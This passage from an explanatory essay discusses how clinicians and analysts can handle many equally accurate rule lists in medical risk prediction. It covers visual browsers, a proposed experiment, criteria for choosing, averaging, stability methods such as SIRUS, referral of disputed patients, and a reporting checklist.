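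Interactive browsers are better suited to a team choosing a model than to a doctor with a patient waiting. TimberTrek, which *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* recommends, arranges decision trees in a sunburst, a chart of concentric rings. The inner ring shows the feature each tree tests first and the outer rings show later tests, so trees that begin the same way sit together. One example displays 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data. The five falling tumour lists would all start in the same part of the inner ring, because they begin with the same rule. Another tool, GAM Changer, lets experts adjust a different kind of readable model by hand to match what they know.

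Iin (2025), in *VAR*, presents a browser for machine-learning developers that plots good trees as coloured points or on a heatmap. It is partly meant for finding models that still work well when certain information is missing, which could help a clinic that can't run every test. But a heatmap of 152 models is a tool for analysts, and a doctor would still need someone to turn the result into a list.

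Any of these displays could be worse than a plain prediction. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians who diagnosed breast images were generally more accurate with AI assistance than without it, but their accuracy was about seven percentage points lower with the third and fourth versions of the assistance than with the first.

### A study that would settle the question

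*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) has a design worth copying. In a field experiment on college admissions, researchers randomly chose which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer saw. If the reviewers' decisions then differ systematically between the two models, the choice of model must be the cause. A hospital could do something similar with rule lists, using the records of past patients so that nobody's treatment is at risk:

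1. Learn two lists and confirm, on patients that neither list learned from, that they are about equally accurate.
2. Give each doctor 20 other past patients, ten on whom the lists agree and ten on whom they disagree. Each list should be right about five of the disputed ten.
3. Ask for the doctor's own estimate of each patient's risk before showing any list.
4. Randomly assign each doctor to see one list, one list with a warning whenever the other disagrees, or both lists in full. Choose at random which list the doctors in the first two groups see.
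5. Ask for a new estimate, a treatment decision and a confidence rating, and record the time taken.
6. Test both kinds of understanding at the end. Doctors could identify the rule that captures a new patient, then say whether the lists show that one illness matters more than another.

Suppose doctors with one list make the right decision for 50% of the disputed patients, and doctors with both lists do so for 60%. A study would need about 40 doctors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, or about 155 per group if the difference were five points. These numbers assume that all the answers are independent, but some patients would mislead most of the doctors. The study should therefore draw on a larger pool of disputed patients and give different doctors different ones.

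The hotel experiment shows why the analysis should separate cases where a doctor's list was right from cases where it was wrong. A second list is useful if it helps doctors reject wrong predictions more often than it leads them to reject right ones. The estimates from step 3 would show whether doctors side with the list closer to their first opinion, and whether their confidence then rises more than their accuracy. The undisputed patients would show the downside of reading a second list when the two agree. Half of the cases in this design are disputed, which may be far more than a clinic would see. The researchers should therefore weight the two kinds of patient by how often the lists disagree in practice.

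## Choosing one list, averaging many or making the learner more stable

An analyst who has found several good lists can publish one of them, average their predictions, or change the learner so that it returns the same list more often. The analyst can also let a doctor decide for patients on whom the lists disagree.

### Choosing one list by criteria set in advance

If a clinic wants one list on a card, someone has to choose it. The safest way is to write down the criteria and their order before anyone sees the lists. An analyst might first discard every list more than one percentage point less accurate than the best, then any that contradict established medicine. From the rest, the analyst could choose the list whose tests cost least, breaking ties in favor of the one whose predictions agree most with those of the other lists.

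To judge whether a list is plausible, clinicians can say in advance whether they expect each feature to raise or lower the risk. They should then check each expectation against the risk among all patients with the feature, not the figure printed in the list. In the invented list for atrial fibrillation, the diabetes line shows 5%, which is below the overall stroke rate of 5.6%, so a reviewer might wrongly reject the rule because diabetes looks slightly protective.

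The cost of testing depends on the order of the rules, because a patient needs only the tests for the rule that captures them and the rules above it. If nobody's diabetes status is on record, 650 of the 1,000 patients need a blood test, but all 1,000 would need one if the diabetes rule came first. Using heart failure instead of diabetes leaves the accuracy unchanged but could replace 650 blood tests with 650 heart scans.

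An analyst can also use fairness to choose among equally accurate lists. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hsu and colleagues as finding that near-optimal sets contain models that do well on fairness. The analyst has to choose the fairness measure first, for example the share of strokes that a list catches among men and among women. Such measures are noisy in small groups, so a list can look fair by chance. If 14% of the men in the stroke data had a stroke, a held-out fifth of them would include about 120 strokes, and the share caught could be off by nine percentage points in either direction.

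Choosing by agreement means taking the most typical list, the one whose predictions differ least from those of the other good lists. In the near-optimal set for the invented data set of 200 patients, "A or B" is the most typical list because its predictions lie halfway between those of "A" and "B", although it makes two more errors than either. The most typical list isn't necessarily the true one, because an illness recorded under many codes can fill the set with nearly identical lists, and the most typical list will then probably use that illness too.

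Without fixed criteria, people can easily choose the list that confirms what they already believe. A cardiologist with the 1,821 good falling lists from the heart disease data could probably find one that features a favourite risk factor, then cite that list as evidence.

Picking the list with the highest validation score avoids that bias but creates another, because the highest score is partly due to luck. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, researchers trained 50 neural networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image data and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. Networks that did well on the validation images often did poorly on the test images, and vice versa. The network whose settings the researchers had tuned was no better than the others.

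The analyst should therefore score the chosen list once more, on patients who played no part in learning or choosing it. This corrects an inflated accuracy estimate and can reveal that a list chosen for the story it tells predicts poorly. It can't reveal such a choice between truly tied lists, because they would probably do equally well on new patients too. The best protection in that case is to publish a rival list that uses different features.

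### Averaging over the posterior

An analyst who doesn't need a card can use all the lists at once. Letham and colleagues predict a patient's risk by averaging over the posterior:

$$p(\text{stroke} \mid x, \mathbf{y}) = \sum_{d} \frac{N_{j1}+1}{N_{j1}+N_{j0}+2}\; p(d \mid \mathbf{y})$$

Here *j* is the line of list *d* that captures patient *x*, and $N_{j1}$ and $N_{j0}$ are the numbers of training patients on that line with and without a stroke. The fraction is the risk printed on the line, and $p(d \mid \mathbf{y})$ is the list's posterior probability.

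In the stroke study, averaging many lists raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775 without extra training, because the sampler had already produced the lists. Random forests reached almost the same AUC but took about 700 minutes per fold, compared with 21 minutes for the rule-list method.

Averaging many lists produces a classifier that is "no longer interpretable", as Letham and colleagues put it. Without interpretability, averaging has to be judged against every other method that predicts well. A penalised logistic regression, which keeps only some of the variables, reached 0.767 on the same data in about three seconds.

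Averaging two very short lists can still give a readable list. The average of "if A" and "if B" is: if A and B, 67.3%; else if A, 39.9%; else if B, 39.9%; else 12.5%. This soon becomes impractical with longer lists. Averaging five stroke lists of seven lines each could need up to $7^5$, or 16,807, lines, because a patient can match any line in each list.

As a compromise, Letham and colleagues suggest predicting with the posterior and showing the user several lists as example explanations. This works when the lists agree, as the Bayesian tumour lists do about the man of 30 with a benign glioma.

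For the 70-year-old woman, the five lists average 46.8%, but none gives her a figure between 22.1% and 94.4%. (The lists come from different folds, so this only roughly approximates a posterior average.) A doctor who sees 46.8% beside a list that gives her 8.7% is reading the reasons for a different prediction, since that list is only one contributor to the average. Showing only lists close to the average would be worse, because it would hide the disagreement, and in this case no list is close. The compromise therefore fails for the patients whose predictions most need explaining, unless the display shows that the lists conflict and gives the posterior probability on each side.

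### Reducing the variation

The simplest way to make a learner more stable is to give it fewer interchangeable rules to choose from. If the analyst merges A and B into one feature, "A or B", before mining, the learner no longer has to choose between them. The merged rule captures 60 patients, 38 of whom had events, so it predicts a risk of 63%. It makes two more errors than "if A". The 20 patients on whom the lists disagreed now all get the same prediction, but it is inaccurate for them, since their observed rate is 40%.

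Raising the minimum support removes antecedents that rest on few patients, but it can also remove the best rule. In the stroke data, hemiplegia over the age of 60 covers about 15% of the strokes. If the mining program applies the threshold separately to patients with a stroke, raising it from 10% to 16% would remove this rule, which has the highest risk in the list.

Requiring the risk to fall from line to line can also help, as it did in the tumour data. Data from more patients can help too, and when those aren't available, medical knowledge can partly compensate. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to write clinical rules. With small samples, its results varied widely between random seeds when it relied on the data alone, and less when it also received medical knowledge and reference thresholds. The comparison used only three seeds. A system given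 medical knowledge is also biased towards what medicine already accepts, so similar results across seeds are not independent evidence for its rules.

Other learners pursue stability directly. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. Divide each continuous feature at fixed points, usually its deciles, so that small changes in the data don't produce new cut-offs.
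2. Grow a random forest, usually of several thousand trees, and turn every branch into a rule.
3. Keep the rules that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees, and drop those that repeat what more frequent rules already express.
4. For each patient, average the outputs of all the remaining rules.

The result is an unordered set of rules. Each rule applies to every patient, giving one figure to those who meet its condition and another to those who don't. Averaging these figures pulls predictions towards the middle. In the researchers' *Titanic* example, one rule gives women in first and second class a 95% chance of survival, but averaging all seven rules can't give anyone more than 66%. SIRUS can still rank people well, but an analyst would have to recalibrate its output before a doctor could read it as a risk.

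Bénard and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to compare it with Bayesian Rule Lists (BRL) and CART, the greedy tree learner. They measured stability by the Dice–Sørensen index, which is twice the number of rules that two models share divided by the sum of the two models' rule counts. The table gives their results on six medical data sets.

| Data | Patients | Stability: SIRUS | BRL | CART | AUC: SIRUS | BRL | CART |
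|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Heart C2 | 303 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Heart H2 | 294 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Heart Statlog | 270 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

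SIRUS had the highest AUC every time, but it used 8 to 24 rules, compared with 2 to 7 for Bayesian Rule Lists. Bayesian Rule Lists were more stable than CART on all six data sets and more stable than SIRUS on two. The result against CART supports Letham and colleagues' guess that their learner would be more stable than decision trees. However, the stability index ignores the order of the rules, which doesn't matter in SIRUS but can change a patient's prediction in a rule list. The scores for Bayesian Rule Lists therefore somewhat overstate their stability.

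Later work has found that SIRUS gives up more accuracy than it needs to. Liu and Mazumder (2025) compared seven methods on about 30 non-clinical data sets, where the task was to predict a number. SIRUS was the most stable but among the least accurate. Their own method, MOSS, computes the best accuracy available at each level of stability, so the analyst can see the trade-off before choosing. In one example, SIRUS explained 74% of the variance in new data, and two of its rules appeared in all five splits of the data. RuleFit, which selects rules for accuracy, explained 85%, but none of its rules appeared in all five. MOSS gave up a little stability on the training data, but it explained 83% of the variance and four of its rules appeared in all five splits.

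Stability scores from different papers are hard to compare. *SR4-Fit* (2026) introduced another rule learner and found that it and RuleFit were the most stable of four methods on six public data sets, while decision trees scored near zero, whereas in Bénard and colleagues' comparison RuleFit was among the least stable. Part of the difference could come from how each study treats cut-offs. Unless the analyst fixes the cut-offs in advance, one tree may split age at 61.4 and another at 61.6, and the index counts these as unrelated rules.

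In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) choose a decision tree by its accuracy and its similarity to other trees. They grow many trees on bootstrap samples from part of the training data, then many more on samples from all of it. They measure the average distance from each tree in the second group to the trees in the first, matching branches by their features, cut-offs and predictions. They keep the trees in the second group for which no other is both closer to the first group and more accurate, and the analyst picks from those.

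On six medical data sets, the closest tree was on average 38% nearer to the first group than the most accurate tree, but its AUC was 0.763 instead of 0.80. That loss may be overstated, because the procedure lets the analyst use test data to find the most accurate tree, and if they do, the 0.80 is partly luck. The gain is easiest to see when a hospital refits its model. In their sarcoma data, doubling the number of training patients changed an ordinary tree by 11.2% of the largest possible distance and theirs by 0.2%. They expect doctors to trust the smaller change more, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

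Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, stabilise the predictions instead of the structure. They train one neural network with a penalty when its predictions differ from those of networks fitted to bootstrap samples. In data on 40,830 heart attack patients, the average gap between a patient's predicted risk and the bootstrap median fell from 5.9 percentage points to 1.9, with almost no change in AUC. A similar approach for rule lists could be to choose the near-optimal list whose predicted risks are closest to the bootstrap medians.

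### What a stable learner can hide

A learner can be made stable by always breaking ties the same way. In bootstrap samples from the invented data set of 200 patients, an ordinary learner returns "if A" and "if B" about equally often. If the programmer changed it to return "if A" unless "if B" made at least ten fewer errors, it would return "if A" in about 98% of samples. The 20 disputed patients would be no better off, and the analyst would lose the warning that disagreement between refits had provided.

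SIRUS has a milder form of this problem. It keeps adding trees until a second run on the same data would share 95% of its rules on average, so repeating the run can't reveal alternatives. Bénard and colleagues prove that, with enough patients, independent samples lead to the same rules, but other rules may predict just as well. They point out that a model that gives everyone the average risk is also simple and stable, but in most cases useless.

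SIRUS handles a pair of proxies sensibly. "If A" and "if B" would appear in about equally many trees, so it would usually keep both. Patients with only one of the features would then get a risk of about 40%. If six codes represent one illness, each might appear in too few trees to pass the threshold, and the model could leave out the illness. Grouping codes first is therefore worthwhile with SIRUS too.

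A stability score is most useful when reported with the number of near-optimal lists. A high score is reassuring when there are few such lists, but when there are thousands, it mostly reflects how the learner chooses among them.

### Referring disputed patients to a doctor

The good lists usually agree about most patients, so a clinic could use them for those patients and ask a doctor to decide about the rest. In the invented data, "if A" and "if B" agree about 180 of the 200 patients and are wrong about 24 of those 180. That is an error rate of 13%, compared with 17% for each list across all 200. Each list is wrong about ten of the other 20, so referring them to a doctor reduces the total number of errors only if the doctor is wrong about fewer than ten.

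Referral can't catch the 24 errors that the lists share.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* tested this approach on blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and two other kinds of scan. At least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others on 1.2% of the images in the most stable combination of data and network design, and on 50% in the least stable. The researchers then formed groups of two, five or ten networks that gave a prediction only when all members agreed. The groups left some images without a prediction but were more accurate on the rest, and two groups of the same size usually agreed with each other more often than two single networks did. On the X-rays, however, the networks within a group also agreed on many wrong answers.

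Some of the disagreement may come from networks that were worse. The study used a lenient test, treating two networks as equally good if the confidence intervals for their accuracies overlapped. McNemar's test is stricter and compares two networks only on the images where one is right and the other wrong. For one design on abdominal CT scans, it left only 12% of the other networks indistinguishable from the best on the test images. The clinic should therefore remove weak models before it counts disagreements, or doctors will spend time on patients whose predictions were never in doubt.

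Requiring every list to agree is too strict when the set of lists is large. In the COMPAS data, it would mean referring 29% of people at a tolerance of one percentage point. A clinic could instead refer a patient when lists with, say, at least a tenth of the posterior probability place the patient on the opposite side of the treatment threshold from the rest.

Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, separate the two mistakes a referral system can make. It can send a correct prediction to a reviewer, which wastes time, or let a wrong one through without review. Their score is based on how far the models' average prediction lies from the decision threshold and how much each model's prediction changes when the input changes slightly. In tests with language models, using a group of models instead of one let far fewer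 wrong predictions through and moderately increased referrals. The analysis assumes that the reviewer is always right, which is unrealistic for doctors.

A clinic can easily check how small changes in a patient's data affect a rule list's prediction, for example by shifting the patient's age by a year to see whether a different rule applies. If the predicted risk then changes a lot, the prediction depends on the exact age cutoff in the list.

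### Making the models agree

Instead of referring disputed patients, an analyst can edit the models until they agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, find the two models that disagree most on a validation set and take the people for whom one model's risk is clearly higher than the other's. They check which model fits those people's outcomes worse and shift its predictions by

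$$z = \lambda(\bar{y} - \bar{f}) + (1-\lambda)(\bar{c} - \bar{f}),$$

where $\bar{f}$ is that model's average prediction for the group, $\bar{y}$ is the observed rate, $\bar{c}$ is the average prediction of all the models, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between fitting the outcomes and reaching agreement. They keep the change only if it reduces the error, then repeat the process.

For patients with only A, "if A" predicts 67.3% and "if B" predicts 12.5%. If 40% of such patients in the validation set had events, "if B" is slightly further from that rate, so the method raises its prediction to about 40%. In the next round, "if A" is the worse model, so the method lowers its prediction to about 40% as well.

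On four non-medical data sets, this procedure reduced the rate of disagreement between models by 91% to almost 100%. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with averaging alone. The edited predictions no longer come from a readable model, but Haghighat and colleagues suggest fitting a single interpretable model to them. For A and B, that model could be the four-line list from the averaging example.

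Making the models agree this way can make their risk estimate look more certain than it is. If the validation set contained only ten patients with A alone, four of whom had events, their risk could plausibly be from 17% to 69%, yet both models would now give 40%. Editing also removes the disagreement that the clinic would have used to decide to refer these patients, so the clinic should record it first.

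Another of their methods, outlier correction, is riskier in medicine. It changes a person's recorded outcome in the training data when the good models, on average, strongly predict the opposite. In the invented data, 14 of the 140 patients with neither feature had events, and the average predicted risk for this group was about 12%. With a cut-off of 15%, the method would relabel all 14 as healthy, and the group's recorded risk would fall from 10% to zero. The researchers tune the cut-off, which might prevent this. But about a third of the strokes in the printed stroke list occurred in patients to whom the list assigns a risk below 10%, and those strokes are not errors in the data.

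### What to report beside a published list

Matijevic and Yau give 100 as the recommended minimum number of bootstrap refits for measuring how much individual predictions vary. The checklist below includes that advice and adds items specific to rule lists. It is meant for use alongside a general reporting guideline for prediction models, such as TRIPOD+AI.

1. **The list itself.** Give the number of patients and events on every line. State whether the accuracy or AUC belongs to this list or is an average over several.
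2. **The vocabulary.** Give the number of antecedents, the minimum support and how it was calculated, the cut-offs for age and other measurements, and any codes merged as proxies.
3. **The search.** Give the settings, the random seed and the way the learner breaks ties. For a sampler, say whether separate chains gave individual patients the same risks.
4. **The alternatives.** State the tolerance and how many other lists fall within it, not counting rewordings. If the search was incomplete, call the number a lower bound. Print at least one good list that uses different features.
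5. **The choice.** State the criteria, when the team fixed them, and how many lists anyone looked at before choosing.
6. **Individual predictions.** Show how much patients' risks vary over at least 100 bootstrap refits, and what share of patients cross the treatment threshold.
7. **New patients.** Report accuracy and calibration for patients who played no part in learning or choosing the list.
8. **Disputed patients.** Describe the patients on whom good lists disagree, and say what a doctor should do when one of them comes in.
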